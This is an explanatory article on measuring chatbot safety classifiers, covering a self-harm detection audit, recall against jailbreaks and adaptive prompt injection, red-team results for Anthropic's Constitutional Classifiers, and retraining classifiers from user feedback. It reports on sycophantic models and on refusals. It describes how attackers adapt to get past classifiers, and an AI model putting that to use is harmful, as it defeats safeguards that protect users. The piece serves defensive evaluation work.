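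The classifier missed at least 80 real cases, and the chatbot, Ash, handled 77 of them. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but Ash interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources. An audit of the classifier alone would have made Ash look much less safe than it was by the researchers' measure, which was whether it offered crisis resources.

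All three failures involved self-injury. In one, the user made an ambiguous reference to "SH" at the end of the conversation. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no helpline number. In the third, Ash calmed the user without mentioning any resources, though the user had received them a week earlier. The researchers counted all three as failures, though they could have argued that some were acceptable.

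The rule became stricter in December because counting a conversation after a single flag had produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with. Because the rule changed, the fall from 45 missed cases to 35 doesn't show that the classifier improved. The September data are somewhat reassuring about the stricter rule, since none of the 318 conversations that the judge had flagged only once or twice was a case in which the user received no crisis resources.

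### What the Ash figures can support

The study reports a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. Its main measure was meant to count only clinician-confirmed cases, but the 800 include 264 conversations in which the clinicians found no risk. Removing these raises the rate to 0.56%. This figure assumes that all 456 conversations flagged by both the judge and the classifier were real cases. The clinicians did not read those 456, so some may not be real cases, which would make the true rate higher.

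To check what the judge might have missed, clinicians also read 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000, without knowing what the judge or classifier had flagged. They found six with suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The judge had flagged all six, along with five harmless conversations, and Ash had offered crisis resources in every case.

This random sample also gives a rough estimate of the classifier's recall. If 1% of conversations involve a risk, about 200 of the 20,000 did. The classifier missed at least 80 of them, so its recall was at most about 60%. The three failures would then be 1.5% of those 200, about four times the reported rate. These estimates rest on only six cases, and the 95% interval for the total runs from about 75 to 430. Even if the total were 430, recall would be at most about 81%.

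Because the clinicians found no failures in 600 random conversations, the researchers used the rule of three to give an upper limit of 0.50% on the failure rate. The calculation is correct, but the rate is per conversation, and only 6 of the 600 conversations (1%) involved a risk and so gave Ash an opportunity to fail. At that frequency, a chatbot that never offered anyone crisis resources would fail in about 1% of conversations, and one that ignored half the people at risk would fail in about 0.50%, the same as the upper limit.

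Someone at risk would want to know how often Ash fails people like them. The random sample contains six such cases, and Ash failed in none of them. The rule of three is unreliable for so few cases, but the exact calculation it approximates still works. If Ash failed in a share *p* of cases, the probability of six successes would be (1 − *p*)⁶, which falls to 5% when *p* is 39%. A conventional two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end, has an upper limit of 46%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* discusses this choice of confidence level for small medical trials in which no patient has suffered harm. Either way, the random sample alone can't rule out that Ash fails more than a third of the people at risk.

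The other evidence makes a rate that high unlikely. Ash offered help in 77 of the 80 cases that the classifier had missed. These cases were probably harder than average, but the judge had still been able to detect them. The judge correctly flagged six cases out of six, which is consistent with a recall anywhere between 54% and 100%. The study allows for this by raising its estimate from three failures to as many as 5.5. That adjustment assumes that Ash does as well on the cases the judge missed as on those it found. If the judge misses some users because they express themselves too indirectly, Ash may miss them too.

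The researchers acknowledge that 600 conversations are too few to reveal rare kinds of failure, and that the users in the sample, who had all agreed to share data for research, may differ from other users. The transcripts are private, so outsiders can't check the clinicians' decisions.

The audit would have been much more informative if the clinicians had also read the 456 conversations that both systems flagged, which would have taken about 23 hours at three minutes each. This would have shown how many were real cases, and therefore what share of the real cases found by the judge were also caught by the classifier.

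The random sample would also need to be larger. To show that Ash fails fewer than 5% of people at risk, clinicians would have to find about 60 at-risk conversations and see no failures in any of them. If 1% of conversations are at-risk, they would have to read about 6,000 random conversations, which would take 300 hours. For the general chatbot in the running example, where harm is ten times rarer, they would have to read 60,000 conversations, which would take 3,000 hours.

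## Tracking precision and recall on adversarial inputs

Random samples of live traffic give a useful estimate of recall when users write without the classifier in mind, as people in distress mostly do. But someone who wants help with a weapon or a fraud can keep changing a request until it works, so the classifier's recall on last month's attacks is a poor guide to its recall on next month's.

### What a fixed set of attacks can show

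A jailbreak is an attempt to get past a chatbot's safeguards. Suppose a company tests its classifier on 1,000 jailbreaks, 100 from each of ten families that use different techniques. The classifier flags every attack in nine families and half of those in the tenth, so its recall on the set is 95%. But once attackers learn which technique works, they will use that one, and recall will fall to 50%. If they can try five times and the attempts are independent, at least one will get through 97% of the time.

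A sample can estimate recall only for the population it comes from. Attackers change that population in response to the classifier, so even a larger test set would not reliably estimate recall on later attacks.

The set is still worth running as a regression test, a check that an update has not broken something that used to work. If recall drops from 95% to 90%, the classifier is missing some attacks it used to catch, and the company should find out why before launch. A rise to 99% shows little if engineers trained the classifier on those same attacks.

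A classifier can score much lower on attacks that are new to it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares safety classifiers on public benchmarks and on new prompts. The classifier with the highest benchmark score fell from 91.0% to 33.8% on the new prompts, while the smallest drop for any classifier was 6.5 percentage points. The top scorer's training data may have included some of the benchmark prompts, but the new prompts were also less openly harmful, so the drop probably has more than one cause.

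Attackers who adapt to a defence are even harder to stop. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) studies AI agents that may read hidden instructions planted by an attacker. Some defences that stopped most attacks on a fixed benchmark let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. The adaptive test used only 40 cases from a subset already known to be vulnerable, so the true gap may be smaller. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports results only for attackers who know which defence they face, with one stated exception.

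Some attackers adapt more slowly. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a detector trained on the first month's data caught 96% to 98% of later attacks at low false positive rates. Weekly retraining raised recall to nearly 100%. A fixed test set may therefore predict recall reasonably well for people who copy familiar jailbreaks, but not for a determined attacker.

### Building and renewing the test set

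*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025) arranges its tests in a grid by how harmful the request is and how sophisticated the attempt to avoid detection is. A company can use the same grid, with levels of sophistication ranging from attacks anyone could copy to those that would take an expert several days.

The grid should include disguised harmless requests. *BELLS-O* applies the same 13 techniques to 620 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. If a classifier flags both harmful and harmless requests disguised the same way, it is probably reacting to the disguise. That may be acceptable for a technique that ordinary users never need, but not for one that resembles translation or fiction.

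Precision on this set means little, as with any enriched set, so the company should report the false positive rate on the harmless requests and measure precision on flags from live traffic.

Ordinary and adversarial requests also need separate scores. *BELLS-O* found that the best specialised classifiers detected about as much harm on direct requests as the best general-purpose models, with detection rates of 93% to 96%. On jailbreaks, the general-purpose models had higher median detection rates on three of four datasets. A company that averaged the two scores could easily choose the wrong system for its main risk.

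Engineers should keep some attack families out of training entirely. If they split attacks at random, near copies will end up in both the training and test sets, and the test will mostly measure memorization. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team kept existing jailbreaks and attacks from automated red-teaming for the final test. They also tested the classifiers on ordinary traffic and on difficult harmless requests, since defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. Even so, Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

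For the running example, a useful set of results would have these parts:

| Part of the test | Figure to report |
|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | Recall |
| Known attacks | Recall for each family, including the worst |
| Families held out of training | Recall for each family |
| Attacks from the latest red-team round | Recall before and after retraining |
| Harmless lookalikes, direct and disguised | False positive rate for each |
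| Random live traffic | Flag rate, and precision from reviewed flags |

After each red-team round, the company should add both failed and successful attempts, so that the new examples include more than the current classifier's misses. It can train the classifier on some testers' attacks and test it on attacks from other testers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* tests on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work Anthropic never used for training. The separation is imperfect because two people can discover the same technique.

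Fixing one weakness can create another, so every retrained classifier needs testing on every attack family. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, show this with a detector that compares a model's internal signals with those for 1,600 reference prompts. They replaced 200 of those prompts with examples resembling one attack family. With Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, the same change lowered detection from 43.8% to 32.4% for the chosen family and from 47.2% to 9.5% for the others.

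### Setting the threshold before comparing recall

Suppose one classifier catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations, while another catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.5%. The first may be better at recognising attacks, or it may simply have a lower threshold. To find out, the company should adjust the thresholds so that both classifiers have the same false positive rate, then compare their recall.

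To allow a false positive rate of 0.5%, a team can score 100,000 harmless conversations and set the threshold so that the classifier flags only the 500 with the highest scores. The team then runs the attacks at that threshold. The sample has to be large because the threshold depends on the few harmless conversations with the highest scores. With only 1,000 conversations and a permitted rate of 0.1%, a single unusual conversation would determine the threshold.

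The harmless conversations also have to resemble real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues first set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated collection of instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, the detector described above then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. With Llama 2, it flagged 23.6% of the harmless prompts and caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across the twelve families. Resetting the threshold with real users' prompts reduced the same detector's false positive rate to 5.4%, but its average detection rate fell to 57.0%.

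Detection averaged 57.0%, but ranged from 3.4% for one family to 96.3% for another. It also depended heavily on the exact threshold. For one family, detection rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. A company should therefore report recall at several nearby thresholds, particularly if it chose the threshold from a small sample.

Measures that summarise performance across all thresholds can hide poor performance at the threshold in use. With Llama 3, the same detector had an average AUC of 0.962 but caught only 17.4% of attacks when Tehabsim and colleagues allowed a 1% false positive rate. These were published attacks that nobody had adapted to the detector.

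### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind. Language models generate training examples from a "constitution", a set of written rules about permitted and restricted content. One classifier checks the user's input and another checks the chatbot's output as it appears. The system was mainly meant to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on nearly all questions in a dangerous subject.

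Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to make it answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. Sharma, Tong and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but a chatbot that refused everything would have resisted the attacks even better. The prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it far too strict to release.

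Anthropic then built a more practical version for chemical weapons and chose thresholds that caught as many jailbreaks as possible within preset limits on false positives. One limit was a rise of at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations. On a fixed collection of synthetic jailbreaks, the share that Claude blocked rose from 14% without the classifiers to more than 95% with them.

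A public demonstration in February 2025 was a harder test. According to Anthropic's announcement of the classifiers, 339 participants made more than 300,000 chat attempts over about 3,700 hours. The system held for the first five days. In the last two, four people got detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Results on the fixed collection could not have predicted this, because participants could change their attacks after each failure.

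The successor system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* evaluates the chatbot's reply together with the user's request. A probe that uses little compute checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. Anthropic compared four systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the chatbot to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

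| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Refusal rate on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final system. They found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

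### Could the difference be chance?

The exchange classifier's discovery rate was less than half that of the last generation, but it rests on only two findings. A one-sided exact test shows how easily chance could produce such a difference. The two systems had 15 findings between them, and the exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%. If both were equally hard to break, each finding would have a 24.5% chance of falling on the exchange classifier. The probability that two or fewer did so is:

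0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25

Chance alone would give the exchange classifier a result this good about one time in four. The final system had one finding in 198,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000, and chance alone would give a result that good about 15% of the time. Its measured rate is nearly four times lower, but the evidence is still weak.

Together, the three newer systems had eight findings in 993,000 queries. If they were as easy to break as the last generation, a difference this large would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. This is better evidence that the newer designs are harder to break, though choosing to combine the systems after seeing the results weakens it.

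The test also assumes that every query is equally likely to lead to a finding. In practice, one skilled person may account for several findings, so the real uncertainty is greater. Even under the test's assumptions, detecting a true halving of the rate four times out of five would take about 54 findings, or nearly two million queries against each system.

### Effort and skill

The discovery rate also depends on who is testing and under what conditions. Before testing the two-stage system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with marking guides. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that got fewer questions answered. It also changed the protected chatbot from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the previous generation to Opus 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Some of these changes probably made the newer systems easier to attack, while others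 may have discouraged people from reporting partial successes. Their combined effect on the rates is unknown.

Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with considerable effort and automated tools. The table does not count these jailbreaks, so someone who saw only the figure of five high-risk findings in 569,000 queries would underestimate what a skilled attacker could do. The final system's rate also does not mean that a real attacker has a one in 198,000 chance with each query, because attackers can reuse and share a single working method.

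The number of queries depends on whom the company counts as a tester. Anthropic's February 2025 figures include only people who passed at least one question. Counting all 13,960 users, who made more than 800,000 chat attempts, would have more than halved the discovery rate without making the system safer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. This excludes people who were not really attacking the system, but a stricter classifier will refuse more queries, which could bring more users into the count and lower its discovery rate.

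*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in published attack success rates. In one comparison, a new method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%, but the new method had 392 attempts at each request and the older one had one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

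A judge whose errors differ between systems can also distort success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce harmful replies half the time, but a judge that is 80% accurate on both gives rates of 60% and 46%. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, some of the highest-scoring submissions earned marks simply for being long, and Sharma, Tong and colleagues believe many were much less useful than their scores suggested.

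A company should therefore publish:

- how many people took part, their experience, and the hours and queries they spent;
- what they knew about the defence, which tools and feedback they had, and how it paid them;
- how many attempts they had at each question, and how it graded success;
- any findings from outside the main programme, including those by government testers.

Testers should also be assigned at random to the old and new systems and attack both in the same period. This takes more work than reusing last year's result, but it removes most of the differences that make Anthropic's four rates hard to compare.

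### Why a flag rate is not a false positive rate

The classifier in the running example has a false positive rate of 0.5%, but it flags 0.58% of all conversations because the flag rate also counts the harmful conversations it catches. If harmful conversations tripled to 3,000 a day, the flag rate would rise to 0.74% with no change in the false positive rate. If attackers found a way past the classifier and recall fell from 80% to 20%, the flag rate would fall to 0.52%, again with no change in the false positive rate.

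A limit on flags can also be too low for the amount of harm in the traffic. In the running example, a limit of 0.1% of live traffic would allow 1,000 flags a day, which is the number of harmful conversations, so even a perfect classifier would use the whole allowance.

Anthropic's headline fall from 0.38% to 0.05% compares a rise in refusals with a flag rate. The 0.38% is the rise that Sharma, Tong and colleagues measured on 5,000 random conversations. It amounts to about 19 more refusals, and Anthropic said in its announcement that it was not statistically significant. The 0.05% is the flag rate from a later shadow deployment. Anthropic describes it as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but it also includes any harmful queries that were flagged.

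The refusal rates in the table are a better basis for comparison. The final system refused about a third more traffic than either intermediate system, so its lower discovery rate may be partly due to a stricter threshold. Anthropic could test this by setting all four systems to the same flag rate on the same traffic and running the same attacks against each.

If reviewers read a random sample of the final system's refused queries and judged 60% of them harmless, its false positive rate would be about 0.03%.

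## Feeding user behaviour back into the classifiers

Users of a chatbot rate its replies, report conversations, appeal against bans and retype requests that it refused. A company can use these reactions to choose conversations for people to label, then retrain its classifiers on the labelled conversations. The reactions make poor labels on their own because they mostly show whether users got what they wanted, which may have been an unsafe reply.

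### What each signal shows

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Replies that pleased or annoyed someone | Harm that the user enjoyed |
| Report | Harm that the classifier missed | Harm that the user asked for |
| Appeal | Mistaken bans and warnings | Mistakes that users put up with, and all missed harm |
| Rephrasing | A misunderstood or wrongly refused request | Whether the user is clarifying or evading |
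| Correction | What was wrong with a reply | Errors that the user can't recognise |
| Abandonment | Possible frustration | Whether the user left satisfied |
| Repeated attempts after a refusal | Inconsistent refusals | Whether the request was legitimate |

Most follow-up messages don't evaluate the previous reply. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82% expressed no view of the reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Even a dissatisfied user may not say what was wrong. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) gives the example of a user who repeated a request for phone wallpaper ideas and added only the word "Best".

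Ratings are particularly unreliable for refusals. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, cites an analysis of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena in which replies that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of comparisons, compared with 36% for other replies. The wording of a refusal also affects how people judge it. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the style of the response explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that adding an explanation to infrequent refusals raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. A company could therefore improve its ratings by rewording its refusals without improving its decisions about what to refuse.

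High ratings can be just as misleading. Sharma and colleagues found that users tended to favourably rate conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Thumbs-up ratings also helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

Abandonment is harder to interpret, because someone who gives up looks the same in the logs as someone who got a complete answer. Kireyev separated the two by comparing nearly identical risky prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In seven of 13 samples with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect, though in one of them users seemed to write more after a refusal, which Kireyev attributes to persistent people trying again. Even a clear effect measures only how much refusals reduce further conversation, and a correct refusal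 may well end a conversation too.

Retries can show that a chatbot applies its rules inconsistently. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) examined requests for stories on sensitive subjects. After a refusal, 17% of the next prompts repeated the same text within two hours, compared with 8% after other replies. For the average user, about 36% of these repeats avoided another refusal. When a chatbot refuses a prompt and then answers an identical one, one of the two decisions is probably wrong, so both conversations are worth labelling. Retries are a weaker sign of an attacker, because where users had sent several related prompts, 83% of first jailbreak attempts came at the start, before any refusal.

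### What reports are worth

Suppose users in the running example report 2% of harmful conversations and 0.05% of harmless ones. In a day, they report 20 of the 1,000 harmful conversations and about 500 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only about 4% of the reported conversations are harmful, but this is 38 times the rate in all traffic.

The reports would make poor labels, because the company would mark 500 harmless conversations as harmful and treat 980 harmful ones as harmless. But the reports are useful for choosing which conversations people should read.

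The usefulness of user reports depends on what the classifier has already caught. If users report harm equally often whether or not the classifier flagged it, 16 of the 20 correct reports concern conversations it had already flagged. The other four are mixed in with about 497 mistaken reports, and reading all 501 takes 25 hours. Reading 501 conversations that scored just below the threshold would find about three missed cases, so user reports are only slightly better for finding them.

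User reports are much more valuable for conversations that the classifier scored low. About one in 486 reports on these conversations correctly identifies harm, while only one in 19,400 of all low-scoring conversations is harmful. Finding one harmful case takes 24 hours of reading reported conversations, compared with 970 hours of reading randomly sampled ones.

These figures are calculated as if users reported all kinds of harm at the same rate. Someone who gets instructions for a fraud has no reason to complain, so the company still needs red-teaming and random samples.

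### From a report to a new classifier

Imagine that a user tells the chatbot he has found a new home for his dog and paid his debts, then asks for help with a letter "so nobody has to sort things out afterwards". The chatbot cheerfully drafts the letter, and the classifier gives the conversation a low score. The next day, he reports the reply. The company can use that report in seven steps:

1. It logs the report with the classifier's score and version.
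2. It removes duplicate reports and puts the conversation in a labelling queue, at the front if someone may be in danger.
3. Two labellers read the conversation without knowing that anyone reported it. They mark a present plan or intention, and an adjudicator confirms the label.
4. The company adds the conversation to the training set, with similar harmful ones and harmless lookalikes, such as people rehoming a dog before moving abroad.
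5. Engineers retrain the classifier and reset its threshold on ordinary traffic.
6. They test the old and new versions on the hidden part of the golden dataset, which has no conversations in common with the training set, and compare the results for each kind of harm.
7. If the new version passes, they run it in shadow, then let it act on a small share of traffic, with the old version ready to take over.

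The lookalikes in step 4 are necessary because a classifier may learn a false pattern from a few similar examples. If the company added only the letter about the dog, the classifier might start to treat rehoming a pet as a danger sign. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that OpenAI's moderation classifier sometimes treated the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful on its own, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained it were hateful.

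Wrong labels also get into the training set despite adjudication. Markov and colleagues looked for them by splitting the set in half, training a model on each half and using it to score the other half. They treated an example as suspect when the model's prediction didn't match the label. People then checked a random sample of the suspect examples, and if more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, all the suspect examples were relabelled.

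### Letting the classifier choose what people label

Most harmful conversations go unreported, and most of the conversations that users do report are harmless, so a company also needs other ways to choose what to label. In active learning, the company uses the current classifier's scores to help choose which examples people label next, then retrains the classifier and repeats the process.

Markov and colleagues give an early account of this method in a deployed moderation system. They drew a large random sample of OpenAI's traffic, masked personal information and scored every item. They then selected items for labelling in three ways:

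- at random, so that part of the training data still resembled ordinary traffic;
- from items with high scores, which were likely to be harmful;
- from items with scores nearest 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

To test the method, they started with 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 items of real traffic, chose about 2,000 for labelling and retrained the classifier. About 40% of the items chosen by active learning were undesired in some way, compared with 3.4% of a random selection. Self-harm content made up 1.85% of the items chosen by active learning and 0.09% of the random selection, so a batch of 2,000 would contain about 37 self-harm examples instead of two. After three rounds, the classifier had improved more in every category than one trained on random selections.

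Active learning uses the classifier's own scores to choose which conversations to label. This works well for harm that the classifier partly detects, like the 150 missed conversations just below the threshold in the running example. The 50 with low scores register as neither harmful nor uncertain, so only the random part of the selection, or a signal from outside the classifier, can bring them to a labeller.

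### When people label only what the classifier flagged

The easiest training set to collect consists of flagged conversations that reviewers have already read. In the running example, each day's flags would supply 800 harmful conversations and 4,995 harmless ones, all correctly labelled if the reviewers do their work well. They would include none of the 200 harmful conversations that the classifier missed. If the classifier misses most indirect hints about suicide, the new training set will contain few of them, and the retrained version will probably miss them too.

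This is a form of selection bias, and the company makes it worse if it adds unflagged conversations to the training set and assumes they are harmless. Doing so trains the next classifier to treat the 200 missed conversations as harmless. Tests built from the same flags won't reveal this problem.

A random sample of all traffic counters the bias, but it will contain few missed cases, so the company should combine it with other sources. The table shows one way to allocate 1,000 labels a day, which take 50 hours of reading.

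| Source | Conversations read | Harmful ones expected | Of these, missed by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flags | 300 | 41 | 0 |
| Scores just below the threshold | 300 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Reports of unflagged conversations | 200 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Random traffic | 200 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

In 30 days, people would label about 1,350 harmful conversations, including about 100 that the current classifier missed. Only one or two of those 100 would come from random traffic. Random traffic is useful mainly because it supplies 6,000 ordinary conversations, almost all harmless, which stop the classifier from learning only what difficult cases look like. It also gives an unbiased check on the other sources. If the few missed cases in it look nothing like those found through reports, the company is collecting the wrong kind of missed case.

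The company can use each random sample twice, as long as it measures the current classifier on the sample before adding it to the training set. It should not use that sample to compare the old classifier with the retrained one, because the retrained one has already learned from it.

### How extra examples of rare failures can backfire

Engineers often repeat rare examples in a training set so that those examples have more influence on the model. Keeman and Keeman (2026) show in *aipsy-judge* how this can go wrong. They trained a small open model to grade chatbot replies in mental health, companionship and coaching conversations. It scored replies on six qualities, such as the safety of any advice and whether the chatbot kept appropriate boundaries with the user. The target scores were a weighted blend of three larger models' ratings, and one psychologist guided the choice of weights.

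About 17% of the replies failed on at least one quality, so Keeman and Keeman first included every failing reply three times in the training data. But 92% of the failures involved advice or boundaries, and tripling them all raised the share of boundary failures in the training data from 17% to 36% and of advice failures from 6% to 13%. The model then scored both qualities too harshly and lost much of its ability to tell better replies from worse ones. They then repeated only the failures that involved neither quality.

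The table compares the judge with the target scores. The first three rows give the intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Measure | Before training | All failures tripled | Only the rarer kinds repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Advice | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Boundaries | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.735 |
| Failures caught | 22% | 37% | 49% |

Tripling every failure helped the judge catch more of them, so a team that tracked only recall would have considered it a success. The repair improved the overall score, but the scores for advice and boundaries were slightly worse than before training. The evidence is also limited, because the table's figures come from the full pool of 3,000 replies, which appears to include most of the training examples, although Keeman and Keeman kept the psychologist's 173 main examples out of training. Their diagnosis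 is still plausible, and any company that repeats rare examples can check for the same fault by comparing the mix of harms in its training set with the mix in live traffic.

### Can a model learn directly from complaints?

Labelling is expensive, so some researchers have tried to train chatbots on users' follow-up messages without asking people to label them. The results are mixed, and researchers disagree about why.

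Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, find the feedback in users' messages too noisy to rely on. They labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from the site behind Chatbot Arena. When they used GPT-4o-mini to detect feedback automatically, it caught only 36% of the turns that contained feedback, with 61% precision. Praise was also a dubious sign of quality. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, partly because some users praised the chatbot for complying with improper requests.

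Liu and colleagues took replies that had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one after showing it the complaint. They trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 rewritten conversations at a time. For comparison, they trained the same models on new answers to random requests, written without any feedback. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and harder requests from WildBench.

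| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, random | MT-Bench, complaints | WildBench, random | WildBench, complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.37 | 6.68 | 28.9 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.19 | 6.86 | 28.7 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 6.02 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.96 | 6.32 | 56.2 | 31.8 |

Using complaints raised scores in three of four cases on MT-Bench but lowered them in all four on WildBench. Most of the drop on WildBench came from showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint, since rewriting the same replies without it gave scores much closer to those for random requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints may teach a model to guess what users want but haven't said, which is unhelpful when the instructions are already clear.

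Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation instead. They made four flawed versions of each of 500 good answers, each with a different kind of planted error, which gave them 2,000 cases in which they knew what needed fixing. They also collected 1,000 cases in which real users had complained. A larger and a smaller model revised each answer with and without the feedback. On the real cases, feedback raised the share of complaints that the larger model resolved from 70% to 89%, and the smaller model's share from 26% to 53%. On the planted errors, the larger model's rate rose from 86.3% to 95.6%. The paper gives two sets of figures for the smaller model, both showing a gain of more than 30 percentage points.

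They then asked a strong LLM judge to choose between the two revisions in cases where only the one made with feedback had resolved the problem. On real complaints, the judge chose the successful revision in only 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's. It often preferred changes of style. If judges have this bias, an experiment that relies on them could make useful feedback look worthless.

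This is a fair criticism of LLM judges, but it doesn't overturn Liu and colleagues' result. Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised answers and did not train a model. They counted a revision as successful if it addressed the user's complaint, which gives an obvious advantage to a model that has read the complaint. They also used another LLM judge to decide whether a revision had succeeded, and its agreement with a human annotator on the real cases was low (kappa 0.24). Agreement was much better on the planted errors (0.81), but the feedback there was always correct, whereas users' complaints are sometimes wrong. Settling the question would require repeating the training experiment and having people grade the results.

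Complaints about refusals need particular care. In Liu and colleagues' samples, refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere, so most complaints concerned poor answers. But a few bad labels can have a large effect. Peng and colleagues used 186,000 pieces of feedback to train a reward model, which scores replies during a chatbot's training. They had corrected about 572 labels where users had objected to a justified refusal. These corrections raised the share of test cases in which the smaller of their two models rated the refusal above a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%. However, the model's score on harmless requests that deserved an answer fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

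A company retraining a safety classifier can avoid much of this dispute. It has expert labels and written rules, so it can measure recall and false positives directly and doesn't need an LLM judge to compare versions. Complaints can still help labellers notice details they might have overlooked, provided the labellers record a first label before reading the complaint.

### Turning feedback into tests

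Feedback can supply test cases as well as training examples. Anthropic's December 2025 post on users' wellbeing describes testing newer models on conversations that users had shared anonymously through the feedback button, in which they had expressed mental health struggles or talked about suicide or self-harm. The new model continues each conversation from the middle and reads the earlier replies as its own. Those replies came from older versions of Claude, which had sometimes handled the conversation badly, so this method, which Anthropic calls "prefilling", tests whether a model can change course after a bad start.

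Anthropic ran a similar test for sycophancy on a broad set of older conversations. The table gives the share of appropriate responses in both tests and in Anthropic's ordinary multi-turn test for suicide and self-harm.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, continued from real conversations | 36% | 91% | 73% | Not given |
| Suicide and self-harm, ordinary multi-turn | 56% | 86% | 78% | Not given |
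| Sycophancy, continued from real conversations | Not given | 10% | 16.5% | 37% |

The continued real conversations separated the models more clearly. Opus 4.5 led Opus 4.1 by 55 percentage points on them, compared with 30 on the ordinary test. The sycophancy results are harder to interpret because Anthropic did not select conversations in which the older model had been sycophantic. Some may have contained nothing to correct, so a perfect model might score well below 100%. Anthropic still concludes that all its models have significant room for improvement. It attributes Haiku 4.5's higher score to training that encouraged the model to push back, which some users could find excessive.

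These figures do not estimate how often Claude responds badly in live traffic, because users chose which conversations to share and older models wrote the first part of each one. Such a set is still very useful as a regression test because it preserves failures that happened in real use. The company should assign all of a user's conversations to either training or testing, to keep near copies of training conversations out of the test.

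### When people manipulate the signals

Users can also send false signals on purpose. On a social network, a group can report someone else's post, but most chatbot conversations are private, so the group would mainly have to report its own conversations. Suppose that 200 people each file ten false reports a day in the running example. Daily reports rise from 520 to 2,520, the share that are correct falls from about 4% to 0.8%, and reviewers need another 100 hours to read them. If the company accepts only one report per account per day, the group can add only 200, and the share that are correct is 2.8%.

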